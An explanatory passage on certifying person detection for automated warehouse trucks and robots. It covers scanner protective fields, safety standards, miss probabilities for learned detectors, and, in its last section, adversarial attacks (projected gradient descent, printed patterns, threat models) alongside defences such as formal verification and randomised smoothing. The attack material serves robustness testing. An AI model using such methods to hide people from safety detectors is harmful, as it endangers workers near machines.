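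The type test does not give the probability of missing a person either. An annex of the standard relates measurement accuracy to the probability of detection, but no laboratory counts how often the scanner misses warehouse workers. Confidence in the scanner rests on the argument that a person's leg is easier to detect than the test cylinder. That argument does not cover clothing that reflects less infrared light than the cylinder.

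### What the truck and robot standards require

EN 1525, the older European truck standard, required detection equipment only to generate a signal that enabled the brakes to stop the truck. ISO 3691-4 requires that the truck actually stop, so the manufacturer has to assess the sensor and brakes as one system, as TÜV Rheinland notes. According to Acktar, electro-sensitive equipment must itself comply with IEC 61496.

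Under the 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4, a truck with more than 500 millimetres of clearance on each side and ahead may drive at its rated speed while person detection is active in the direction of travel, but the limit is 0.3 metres per second when detection is muted. ISO's final draft of the current edition (2023) adds a definition of "active detection field" and has a separate clause on tests for detecting people. According to Pilz's *Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published* (2023), the new edition also allows higher speeds in restricted zones, based on a detailed hazard analysis and additional protective measures.

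ISO 10218 applies to robot arms. Its 2025 edition incorporates a method called speed and separation monitoring from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066. The central quantity is the protective separation distance, which *Safe physical HRI* (2019) describes as the shortest permissible distance between any person in the shared workspace and any hazardous moving part of the robot. It is a sum of six terms:

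S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Z_r

Sₕ is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops. Sᵣ is the distance the robot travels during its reaction time, and Sₛ is the distance it travels while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the sensing field before the sensor detects it, and the two Z terms cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

The separation distance for a robot arm includes how far a person can walk towards it before it stops. ISO 13855, the standard on where to place protective devices, sets a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). If an arm takes 0.4 seconds to react and stop, this adds 0.64 metres. The usual calculation for trucks leaves this distance out. SICK's formula for vehicles uses only the vehicle's speed, on the assumption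 that the person "recognizes the danger and stands still".

### The protective field for the warehouse truck

At 1.5 metres per second, the truck takes 0.3 seconds to trigger its brakes. The scanner accounts for 0.09 of these, because at a common setting it evaluates two scans of 40 milliseconds each and needs another 10 milliseconds for its output. SICK's formula adds several supplements to the stopping distance:

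| Part of the field | Length in mm |
|---|---|
| Travel while the scanner responds (0.09 s) | 135 |
| Travel while controller and brakes respond (0.21 s) | 315 |
| Braking distance | 1,125 |
| Worn brakes (10 per cent of the three lines above) | 158 |
| Measurement tolerance of the scanner | 65 |
| Measurement errors from nearby reflectors | 350 |
| Feet in front of the detected leg | 150 |
| **Total** | **2,298** |

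The protective field therefore has to be 2.3 metres long, although the truck stops in 1.6 metres. The reflector supplement applies if a retroreflector, such as a reflective marker on a rack, is within six metres of the field. The foot supplement applies to trucks with less than 120 millimetres of ground clearance. The 10 per cent added for brake wear follows one of SICK's examples. For a real truck, the figure should come from its documentation.

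Certifying a laser scanner does not prevent users from leaving gaps in its protection. DGUV's *Using laser scanners* (2015) reports that users of scanners on transport vehicles, including trucks in narrow aisles, often ignored the manufacturer's supplements or did not understand well how scanners work. This left an unprotected strip along the edge of the field.

Requiring more scans in a row makes the scanner less sensitive to drifting dust but delays its response. At the maximum of 16 scans, it takes 0.65 seconds to respond, which adds 0.84 metres to the truck's stopping distance.

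If the person keeps walking towards the truck, the field has to be much longer. The truck takes 1.8 seconds to react and stop, and the person can walk 2.9 metres in that time, so the field would have to be 5.2 metres long. If somebody steps in from the side, the width of the field matters more than its length. For a truck one metre wide, the supplements add 0.57 metres on each side. A person walks across that strip in about 0.35 seconds, when the truck has barely begun to brake.

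Driving more slowly helps here and needs no learned component. According to SICK, German rules for narrow aisles require a truck to slow automatically to 2.5 kilometres per hour, or to stop, before it leaves the aisle. At that speed the truck in the example stops in 0.45 metres, so it would not reach a person who steps out one metre ahead, whereas at full speed it would hit them.

### What a flat scan misses

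SICK requires a scan plane no higher than 200 millimetres on vehicles and suggests 150. At this height the scanner can detect a standing leg or a person lying on the floor. But the beam passes under the raised forks of another truck, a load that juts out of a rack, or a worker who leans into the aisle from a raised platform. Blaise (2026), an engineer at the French occupational safety institute INRS, lists the risk that a mobile machine strikes an obstacle, which then falls on somebody. The scanner cannot prevent this if the obstacle hangs above the scan plane.

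Conventional sensors can also miss people. SICK warns that a retroreflector near the field can delay or prevent the detection of a person. On the long-range version, shiny metal can have the same effect at certain angles. An attacker could also cause errors deliberately with a laser. But the manufacturer knows about the retroreflector and shiny metal problems and can state a remedy for each, namely a longer field and no reflectors at scan height. A maker of neural networks cannot offer a similarly complete list of weaknesses and remedies.

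A more fundamental difficulty is that a certified sensor cannot provide the whole safety function if stopping the robot depends on uncertified software. A truck that loses power can brake mechanically and stand still, but a two-legged robot may fall over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* uses a light curtain, a fixed row of beams at the edge of the humanoid's area, to protect people from the robot. Established methods can evaluate the curtain and the safety controller. However, the robot's stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride, and the paper does not claim a validated failure rate for that part of the system.

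### What the caution costs

Stopping for every object in the field is safe, but it takes time and space. SICK advises leaving a gap between the field and the rack, and warns that goods protruding into a narrow aisle at scan height will cause unwanted stops.

Few studies measure the lost productivity. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* comes closest. Its method tracks people by camera, maps where they spend their time, and compares alternative zones by cost, cycle time and floor space. The cameras only help choose the zones, which the scanner still enforces.

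The truck's figures allow a rough estimate of the time lost. Suppose it stops for a piece of packaging film that blows away at once, restarts after two seconds and accelerates as quickly as it brakes. It loses 3.5 seconds. Ten such stops an hour would take up 1 per cent of its working time, which most operators would accept, but a hundred would take up almost 10 per cent. Muting the detection loses more time than a stop, because the truck then needs 67 seconds to travel 20 metres at 0.3 metres per second, instead of 13. The scanner's range also limits the truck's speed. At 3 metres per second the field would have to be about 6.5 metres long, which is beyond the range of the 5.5-metre version. An operator who loses a lot of time to stops and slow travel also has a motive to shorten the field.

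### 3D sensors and cameras

Newer safety sensors scan a volume instead of a plane, so they can detect an overhanging load. IEC (2018) extended the scanner standard to 3D devices and introduced a less demanding class, Type 2, which the IEC 61496 series limits to PL c. The truck's system for detecting people must meet PL d, so a Type 2 sensor can supplement a planar scanner by detecting raised forks but cannot replace it. The 2025 edition of the standard has no requirements for outdoor use and excludes devices without their own light source, such as ordinary cameras.

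Sensing in three dimensions does not distinguish people from boxes either, and the IEC standard does not address complex classification of detected objects. Camera systems can attempt it, and since February 2026 DGUV's *GS-BAU-71* has provided a test principle for systems that distinguish people from objects by shape. It refers to GS-BAU-70, the assistance-system test principle from which Beckers takes the definition, so it does not allow such cameras to replace the scanner.

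A camera may therefore slow the truck near people, provided the scanner can still stop it whatever the camera detects. This improves safety without weakening the argument for separation. However, this arrangement does not let the truck pass close to a box at full speed and stop only for the person beside it. That would require letting the detector cancel or shorten a stop, and every person it mistook for a box would then be a failure of the safety function.

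## The case for measuring how often a learned detector misses people

A truck that passes boxes at full speed and stops only for people needs a detector that can cancel a stop. Some engineers would allow this if the manufacturer measures the probability that the detector misses a person and finds it low enough. They argue that the scanner covers only a single plane and stops the truck for any object, while a camera with a learned detector covers the full height of the aisle and can tell a person from a pallet.

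They add that every sensor fails at some rate. Sonair's 3D ultrasonic sensor, ADAR, has a PL d rating and a PFH below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, according to All About Industries. That is at most one dangerous failure in about 760 years of continuous operation. If buyers accept this rate from electronics, it is hard to see why they should reject it from a neural network, although the comparison is not quite fair because a PFH covers faults in the device and not people whom a working sensor fails to detect. This arguably strengthens the case for measurement, since a measured miss probability would cover those missed people, whom the ratings of conventional sensors leave out.

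### Who makes the case

In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) at Fraunhofer IKS, a research institute in Munich, argue that conventional safety measures often restrict autonomous machines too much and that AI-based perception is a promising alternative. They concede that technical and legal obstacles still prevent the use of AI in safety-critical applications. The institute is also helping to build a prototype camera system meant to outperform light barriers (Fraunhofer IKS, *PROTECT*).

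Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, compare five ways to reconcile learned components with functional safety standards. They score each for development work, hardware cost, difficulty and the effort needed after retraining, where lower is better. Measuring the rate of dangerous outputs scores 5, the same as relying on a long record of use. A separate safety monitor, which is the role of the truck's scanner, scores 7 because it needs extra hardware, and a set of three or more redundant networks scores 11. These scores are rough judgements and do not rank the approaches by safety. Of measurement's five points, two reflect engineers' lack of experience with it and two reflect the need to measure and assess the outputs again after every retraining.

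### From one image to one encounter

Suppose the truck's camera takes ten images a second. For each image the detector outputs boxes, each with a label and a confidence value, and the software discards any box below a confidence threshold. A person without a matching box is a false negative. The per-image miss rate is the number of false negatives divided by the number of people in the test images.

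Safety depends on whether the truck stops during an encounter, which usually spans several images. If a person steps out three metres ahead, the truck needs 1.6 metres to stop, so it can travel about 1.4 metres before it has to brake. Travelling that distance takes 0.95 seconds, enough for nine images. Suppose the detector misses the person in 10 per cent of images. The table gives the resulting miss probability for three stopping rules.

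| Detections needed for a stop | If errors in the nine images are independent | If the detector misses all nine images or none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 10 |
| 2 of 9 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 10 |
| 3 of 9 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 10 |

The same per-image miss rate is therefore compatible with one missed person in a billion encounters and with one in ten.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* runs this calculation in the opposite direction, from a safety target to a requirement for single images. The detector in question looks for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The target allows it to miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. It has twelve images to work with and needs six detections to confirm a sign, so it fails if it misses the sign in seven or more. With a per-image miss rate p, the probability of that is

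P(miss) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

This reaches the target at p = 0.124. The paper sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, which gives a miss probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵. A detector that misses the sign in one image in ten would therefore meet the requirement.

The formula assumes independent errors, which is doubtful for the truck. Nine images of a man crouching behind a pallet, taken within a second, look nearly the same. Suppose the errors are independent in most encounters, but in one out of 10,000 the detector cannot recognise the person in any image. The per-image miss rate rises only from 10 to 10.01 per cent, a change that no test report would show, but the probability of missing the person for the whole encounter rises to at least one in 10,000. The manufacturer therefore has to count missed encounters, since it cannot calculate them from missed images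 without knowing how the errors are linked.

### Why mean average precision does not answer the question

Developers usually report mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 calculated from recall and precision. Recall is the share of people in the images whom the detector finds, so it equals one minus the per-image miss rate. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, because the detector keeps more doubtful boxes. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mean average precision is the mean of those averages across all object classes.

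Averaging over classes can hide poor detection of people. Suppose one detector scores 0.80 for people and 0.95 each for pallets and forklifts, while another scores 0.96 for people and 0.87 each for the other two. Both have a mean average precision of 0.90, but the second is a much better choice for the truck.

Even the score for people alone does not determine the miss rate, because it averages over all thresholds and the truck uses only one. The same detector might find 98 per cent of people at a low threshold and 85 per cent at a high one. The score can also understate the detector's performance, because a box around a man's legs may overlap the true box too little to count as correct, although the truck would stop for it.

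### False alarms, distance and delay

A detector that reports a person in every image never misses anyone, so a low miss probability means little without the rate of false alarms. At ten images a second, the truck processes 36,000 images an hour. If one empty image in a thousand produces a false detection and a single detection triggers a stop, the truck stops unnecessarily 36 times an hour. At 3.5 seconds per stop, it loses 3.5 per cent of its working time. If the software waits for a second detection within the same nine images, and false alarms are independent, unnecessary stops fall to one every three and a half hours. But the table shows that this rule makes missed encounters 82 times as likely. The rule also would not prevent stops caused by a coat on a hook, because the coat looks like a person in every image.

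A detector can recognise a person and still place them too far away. Morikawa and Matsubara apply their method to a learned distance measurement whose errors follow a normal distribution. Suppose the truck's distance errors have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. To keep the chance of a dangerous overestimate below one in ten million, the truck needs a margin of 5.2 standard deviations, or 52 centimetres. With a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, the margin grows to 1.56 metres, about as long as the whole stopping distance. The scanner's measurement tolerance, by comparison, adds 6.5 centimetres. Large errors may well be more common in practice than a normal distribution predicts, so even these margins could be too short.

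A detection that comes too late for the brakes should also count as a miss. The truck needs 0.3 seconds to trigger its brakes, including 0.09 seconds for the scanner. A camera system that took 0.3 seconds instead of the scanner's 0.09 would lengthen the stopping distance from 1.6 to 1.9 metres. It would also have time for only seven images, instead of nine, of the person who steps out three metres ahead.

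### The target for the warehouse truck

The truck's limit of one miss in ten million encounters is the permitted PFH divided by the number of encounters per hour. Morikawa and Matsubara take the same formula from IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification for safety sensors. The table shows the results for three ratings, including SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard.

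| Encounters per hour | SIL 1 (PFH below 10⁻⁵) | PL d (PFH below 10⁻⁶) | PL e (PFH below 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

In a busier warehouse with an encounter every minute, the truck's detector would need a miss probability six times lower to keep the same rating. A manufacturer that declares a miss probability therefore also has to declare the encounter rate it assumed.

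Under the target, every miss counts as dangerous. The risk assessment in ISO 13849-1 already accounts for whether people can avoid the hazard when it sets the required performance level. A manufacturer might ask to multiply the miss probability by the share of people who would not notice the truck and step aside, but that would relax the requirement a second time for the same reason.

### Does PFH cover a missed person?

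A long-standing objection is that performance levels have nothing to do with recognition. *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* (2016), a paper on agricultural field robots, hypothesizes that safety levels set requirements for functional safety, not performance, and so do not directly apply to detection algorithms. It supports this with the way IEC 61496 describes its types of protective equipment. On this reading, a camera running on PL d hardware could miss one person in ten and keep its rating.

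*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* explains that aviation guidelines also deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software. They instead require more rigorous development of software whose failures would be more severe, on the theory that software contains design errors and does not fail at random. Morikawa and Matsubara likewise believe that current functional safety standards rule out a design with an explicit probability of violating a safety requirement.

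The aviation paper responds by treating the input images as random draws, even though the network itself is deterministic. The network's probability of failure is then the probability of drawing an input on which it errs. Suppose a detector always misses people who carry a large panel in front of them, and one encounter in 50,000 involves such a person. These encounters alone add 2 × 10⁻⁵ to the miss probability, which is 200 times the truck's target.

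The objection is right that a PFH calculated under ISO 13849-1 leaves out recognition errors. That is a reason to count these errors separately and add them to the total rather than ignore them, because a truck that fails to recognize a worker can injure them just as badly when its electronics are working.

Even with that reply, a difficulty remains, because a miss probability depends almost entirely on the site, whereas a relay's failure rate depends on it only somewhat. If the same detector moves to a joinery where one person in fifty carries a panel, its miss probability rises to at least 2 per cent. The figure applies only under stated operating conditions, and it will be wrong if the test data do not represent them. It is also an average over people. A detector with a miss probability of 10⁻⁷ could still miss one worker every time, if that worker enters the truck's path rarely enough.

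### What the sensor standards offer

IEC TS 62998-1 (IEC, 2019) comes closest to setting a limit on missed people. It applies to sensors that protect people where product standards, such as IEC 61496 for scanners, lack some of the necessary provisions. It sorts sensors into performance classes, and Morikawa and Matsubara reproduce the limits for these classes. In class E, which corresponds to SIL 3 (equivalent to PL e), the probability of a dangerous output must stay below 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. In class D, presumably the counterpart of PL d, the limit is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

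These limits fit the formula if the sensor has to react four times an hour, which is also the rate above which ISO 13849-1 classes exposure as frequent. The truck has ten encounters an hour, so a detector that only just met the limit for class D would have a dangerous failure rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which falls in the band for PL c.

IEC is turning the specification into a full standard. Voting on the draft, *Varnost strojev* (Slovenian for "Safety of machinery"; IEC, 2026), closed on 1 May 2026, and a standards catalogue gives September 2027 as the publication date. According to the draft's introduction, general functional safety standards do not give enough guidance to prevent sensors from failing to detect people under certain environmental conditions. The draft covers sensors that classify people and distinguish them from other objects, as the truck's detector must.

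Its definitions also bear on the dispute about PFH. "Loss of detection capability" means that the sensor fails to detect something within the manufacturer's stated limits of use. "Failure to danger" is any failure that leaves the sensor unable to perform its safety function within the stated response time. Missing a worker in a normally lit aisle fits the first definition, and detecting one too late fits the second, even if no hardware has broken. The draft includes a table of numerical limits for loss of detection capability caused by environmental interference.

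Certifiers have already used the 2019 specification, though for a conventional sensor. TÜV Rheinland's *First-ever Certification of a Safety Laser Scanner for Outdoor Use* describes a SICK scanner that has to work in fog, rain and snow. Like a learned detector, an outdoor scanner can miss a person because of its surroundings even when it is working properly.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 will directly address AI in safety functions. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance part lists both AI within a safety-related function and conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe. The specification would therefore cover both the camera that triggers the brakes and the scanner that backs it up. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024, but no published edition appears to exist as of early December 2026, so nobody can yet certify a detector to it.

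### A test in dim light

A miss probability is an average over the operating conditions, and a manufacturer also needs to know how much it rises in difficult ones. The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025), on statistical methods for testing the robustness of neural networks, includes a method based on drops in performance. The tester measures performance under expected conditions, measures it again with a disturbance, and calculates the difference. The network counts as robust to that disturbance if the drop is smaller than a threshold. The tester must set the threshold beforehand and justify it by the task and its context, so a manufacturer cannot choose it to fit the results.

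Suppose the truck's aisle normally has 200 lux, and 50 lux when a row of lamps fails. The tester sets the threshold at 0.5 percentage points. An assistant steps out from behind the rack 2,000 times in normal light, then repeats every walk in dim light, in the same clothes and from the same spot. The draft describes such matched pairs, in which only the disturbance should differ.

| | Normal light | Dim light |
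|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Missed | 4 | 10 |
| Share missed | 0.2 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

The drop is 0.3 percentage points, so the detector passes. Comparing the results pair by pair can show more than this difference does. Of the ten misses in dim light, perhaps three also occurred in normal light and seven are new, while the detector found one person in dim light whom it had missed in normal light. The change of light would then have altered the outcome in eight pairs, although the total numbers of misses differ by only six.

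The detector would pass this test and still be unusable, because 0.5 per cent is 50,000 times the truck's target. A detector that missed 20 per cent of people in both kinds of light would have no drop and would count as perfectly robust. If a good detector's miss probability rose from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, the drop would be only 0.0001 percentage points, far below the threshold, but the miss probability would be ten times the target.

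The tester can avoid this by setting a limit on the miss probability in each condition. A second method in the draft suits this purpose. The tester estimates the probability of a violation and compares it with a critical value fixed in advance. The limits need not be equal. If one encounter in twenty is in dim light, the detector could have a miss probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸ in normal light and 10⁻⁶ in dim light, and the average would be 9.75 × 10⁻⁸, just under the target. But someone who always worked in the dim aisle would face ten times the intended risk. Confirming any of these probabilities would take far more than 2,000 walks.

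The draft also requires testing meaningful combinations of disturbances, such as dim light with a dirty lens. It recommends another check when developers move a network to different hardware. Truck computers often run a network with less precise numbers than the computers that trained it, and the rounding can change the output, so a miss probability measured in the laboratory may not hold for the version on the truck.

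### What today's certificates cover

At least one learned person detector has a functional safety rating. In *Safer industry thanks to AI* (April 2025), Invanta announced that its NeuraSafe camera had reached SIL 1 under EN 61508, and called it the first camera sensor of its kind with such a certificate. TÜV issued the certificate, according to the Czech weekly Technický týdeník. The learned component performs the safety function itself, as the camera can slow a robot when somebody enters a warning zone and stop it when they enter the critical zone.

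SIL 1 is not enough for the truck, whose person detection must meet PL d, which has a PFH limit ten times lower. Invanta's announcement included no miss probability, so buyers cannot tell from it whether the rating covers people the camera fails to recognise or only the electronics and the development process. Invanta's founder, Vit Rasovsky, said the company was already working on higher levels.

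German accident insurers test person detectors directly, but as warning devices. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026) sets out the GS-BAU-71 procedure. A test person between 1.50 and 1.90 metres tall takes up at least 20 positions in the open, standing or kneeling, once in a high-visibility vest and helmet and once in ordinary clothes. In ten or more further positions, a pillar or board hides about a third of the body. The detector must give a warning every time. It must also ignore a cylinder roughly the size of an oil drum, even one in the colours of a high-visibility vest.

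Several of these conditions, particularly the partial concealment, match the case of the man behind the rack, but others are easier. The machine stands still, the light is between 50 and 80,000 lux, there is no heavy rain, dust, fog or smoke, and the tester may take the detection time from the manufacturer's documents if it does not exceed 0.3 seconds. Before each trial somebody covers and then uncovers the sensor, so the trial tests detection of a person already in place rather than one walking into view. Read literally, the rules for open positions require at least 86 trials, and a detector that missed one person in a hundred would have about a 42 per cent chance of passing them all.

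LUIS, a German manufacturer, advertises a camera with certificates for GS-BAU-71 and GS-BAU-70. The certificates make the camera eligible for funding from accident insurers but do not include a performance level.

Certifiers can also assess how a company develops its AI. In August 2026, TÜV Rheinland (2026) completed its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles. The certificate covers the management processes at a development centre of the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng. Kurzidem and colleagues use the same specification as a model for industrial person detection. Such a certificate may give a buyer some confidence in the developers, but a well-run process can still produce a detector that misses too many people.

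### How far current detectors are from the target

Few published results for industrial settings count missed encounters. In *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, a bachelor's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) tried to develop a camera system in line with ISO 13849-1 and ISO/PAS 8800. Their network monitors the entrance to a hazardous area and classifies each approaching person as authorised or unauthorised. The best version was correct 97 per cent of the time, with a small group of people in an unchanging setting.

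This is weak evidence about the truck, because the network identifies known people and does not have to detect strangers in an aisle. The figure also combines the dangerous error of admitting an unauthorised person with the nuisance of turning away an authorised one. If every error were dangerous, ten decisions an hour would produce 0.3 dangerous failures per hour, 300,000 times the limit for PL d. The thesis recommends more varied data and wider testing before anyone relies on such a system.

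Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) are firmer about driverless freight trains in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*. They conclude from the performance data available to them that a single learned channel cannot achieve the hazard rate for SIL 3, a stricter level than the truck needs. They propose two independent channels and a voter that reports an obstacle as soon as either detects one.

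This would make the truck's target much easier to reach. Two independent detectors that each missed one person in 3,200 encounters would both miss the same person about once in ten million encounters. The voter would also pass along both detectors' false alarms. Fraunhofer IKS's *Person and Object Detection* describes a similar approach for factories, combining whole-object and body-part detection, depth and motion analysis, and several cameras.

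The gain depends on the channels failing for different reasons. If one in a hundred of a detector's misses has a cause that also makes the other detector miss, the pair misses a person at least once in 320,000 encounters, about 30 times the target. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest two differently trained networks as one way to build the channels. Different training may help with a man in unusual clothes, but if both networks use the same camera, a rack that blocks its view of him hides him from both.

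## The case for testing against deliberate attacks

Two networks that share a camera can share a weakness that ordinary workers never trigger. A pattern designed to hide a person from one detector often works on others, including some its designer has never seen. A measured miss probability applies only when encounters are roughly random, which they are not when someone searches for such a pattern. Security researchers therefore want manufacturers to test detectors on the worst input an attacker could find, as well as on typical inputs.

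### Random noise and chosen noise

A much simplified detector shows how far the two can differ. It multiplies each of 100,000 brightness values by a weight of plus or minus 0.0001, adds the results, and reports a person if the sum is above zero. A man in the aisle produces a sum of 5. A change of 2 levels in every brightness value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, would be too small for anyone to notice by eye.

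If each value goes up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel out, and the sum typically shifts by 2 × 0.0001 × √100,000, or 0.06. If someone chooses each direction according to its weight, every change pushes the sum the same way. The sum then falls by 2 × 0.0001 × 100,000, or 20, and the detector no longer reports the man. Random noise would have to shift the sum by 79 times the typical amount to cause this failure, so a tester could add noise to images for years without seeing it. A neural network is more complicated than a sum, but it behaves much like one for small changes around a given image.

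A second difficulty is estimating how often attacks will happen. Suppose a printed pattern hides its wearer in half of all encounters, and somebody wears it in one encounter out of a million. That adds 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the truck's miss probability, five times its whole target, although it amounts to only one attack per truck in 11 years of continuous operation. If nobody wears the pattern, it adds nothing. Test images cannot establish the attack rate, because it depends on what people decide to do and can jump in the week after somebody publishes a pattern that works.

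### What an attacker knows, can reach and wants

A test against deliberate attacks needs a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker knows, can access and wants to achieve. Without one, the claim that a system is "resistant to attack" has no definite meaning.

An attacker's knowledge can range from everything about the network, including its weights (a white-box attack), to only its outputs (a black-box attack). *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI*, from ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, classifies test methods by how much the attacker knows. A proposed standard for evaluating image recognition, on the website of BSI, the British standards body, grades attacks into four levels of "attack potential" based on the attacker's knowledge, the computing time, the number of queries to the network, and how visible the manipulation is.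 For low-risk uses, such as image recognition on a personal device, the laboratory would concentrate on attacks that need little knowledge.

The truck is not a low-risk use, and it is reasonable to assume that an attacker has full knowledge of its AI system, because they could buy a second-hand truck of the same model and read the weights from its computer.

The attacker's access matters more than their knowledge when choosing a realistic test. In much of the research, the attacker can alter individual pixels after the camera has taken the picture. On the truck, that requires control of the data passing from the camera to the neural network, and an intruder with that much control could simply delete the person from the detector's output. An attacker without that control has to use physical means, such as clothing, objects on the racks or light aimed at a sensor.

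The attacker's aim determines what counts as a successful attack. Hiding a person from the truck is dangerous. Making the truck detect somebody who is not there only stops it, which delays work but hurts nobody, unless a load falls off or the attacker wants the truck to block an exit. An attack on localisation may aim to cause any large position error, or to steer the truck to a particular place, which is harder.

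### Searching for the worst image

ISO/IEC's draft on statistical methods measures adversarial robustness as the share of inputs that a network misclassifies when the attacker may change each input by up to a fixed maximum. One of the search methods it names is projected gradient descent. The tester starts with an image x and a change δ that is zero or small and random, then repeats one step many times:

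δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ)), −ε, +ε)

L is a loss, a number that rises as the detector becomes less confident that the picture contains a person. The gradient ∇L shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The step moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, as in the simplified detector above, and the clip function then cuts back any change larger than the bound ε. Researchers often set ε to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. The network is not a simple sum, so the best direction changes as the picture changes, and the tester therefore takes dozens of steps and tries several starting points.

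The Carlini/Wagner attack, which ETSI lists among the methods requiring full knowledge of the network, looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the network err. The size of that change shows the tester how close the detector was to failing on each image, even where it did not fail within the bound.

A tester who finds an image that fools the system has proved that a weakness exists. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the system is robust, because a better search might have succeeded. Manufacturers therefore have an incentive to test less thoroughly, since a cursory test produces a better result. A test report is of little use unless it lists the search methods, the number of steps and the number of starting points.

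Two figures usually summarise the outcome. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct results that the attack turns into errors, while accuracy under attack is the share of all cases in which the detector is still right. They can rank detectors differently, as in this example with 1,000 people:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Found without attack | 980 | 900 |
| Of these, lost to the attack | 490 | 432 |
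| Attack success rate | 50 per cent | 48 per cent |
| Found under attack | 490 | 468 |
| Drop in people found | 490 | 432 |

Detector B has the lower attack success rate and the smaller drop, but it finds fewer people in both conditions. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) warn in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that a network may look more robust under some metrics than others. They compare this with "fairness hacking", in which developers choose the fairness measure that makes their system look best. For the truck, the figure that matters is the number of people missed under attack, which a manufacturer should count per encounter.

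### What a proof covers

A failed search for an attack proves little, so some researchers prefer a mathematical guarantee. Formal verification, the subject of ISO/IEC 24029-2, aims to show that no permitted change to an input can alter the network's result. According to the draft on statistical methods, formal methods can provide guarantees but may be unable to check every property, while statistical methods explore more widely but guarantee nothing. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) reports that the European standards bodies had not yet adopted 24029-2 as a European standard.

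One common technique calculates with ranges instead of single values. For example, an artificial neuron might compute 2a − 3b + 1 and report a person if the result exceeds 0.5. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the result is 1.4. If an attacker can change both inputs by up to 0.1, the lowest possible result is 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 + 1 = 0.9, so no attack within that bound can hide the person. With a bound of 0.2, the lowest result is 0.4, which is below the threshold, so an attack could hide the person.

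The method calculates each layer's ranges from those of the layer before and treats neurons as independent even when they depend on the same pixel. It therefore allows for combinations of values that no image can produce, and in a deep network the ranges soon become wider than the values that can really occur. A failed proof may mean either that an attack exists or that the calculation was too coarse. A successful proof holds for every change within the bound, but only around the image tested, so proofs for a thousand pictures of people in an aisle do not cover a new picture outside those bounds.

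Randomised smoothing scales to larger networks. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and takes the most frequent answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that this answer cannot change as long as the attacker's change stays within a radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is a lower limit on the probability of the most frequent answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The radius is a distance in the ordinary geometric sense: square the change in every pixel value, add up the squares and take the root. With σ = 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the researchers could guarantee the right answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49 per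 cent of images.

This radius is tiny compared with the change that anything a person could wear would make to the image. Turning one pixel from black to white changes its three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. Suppose the truck's camera takes 640 by 480 pixel images and covers a width of six metres at a distance of three metres. A printed square 40 centimetres wide at that distance fills about 43 by 43 pixels. If the square changes each colour value in those pixels by 0.5, the distance is 37, or 64 times the guaranteed radius.

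The usual bound of 8 brightness levels per pixel doesn't represent printed patterns well, for a similar reason. It permits a faint change across the whole picture, while a printed pattern changes only a small area, as strongly as ink allows. Passing or failing the bounded test therefore doesn't establish whether a detector would miss people in patterned jackets. Researchers have devised separate guarantees for patches up to a stated size, which at least address this kind of localized change.

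Smoothing also takes time, because the probability p has to be estimated from many copies of each image. Showing with 99.9 per cent confidence that p is at least 0.99 takes nearly 700 copies, and the network must give the same answer for all of them. To process ten images a second, the truck would have to run its network about 7,000 times a second.

### Printed patterns against person detectors

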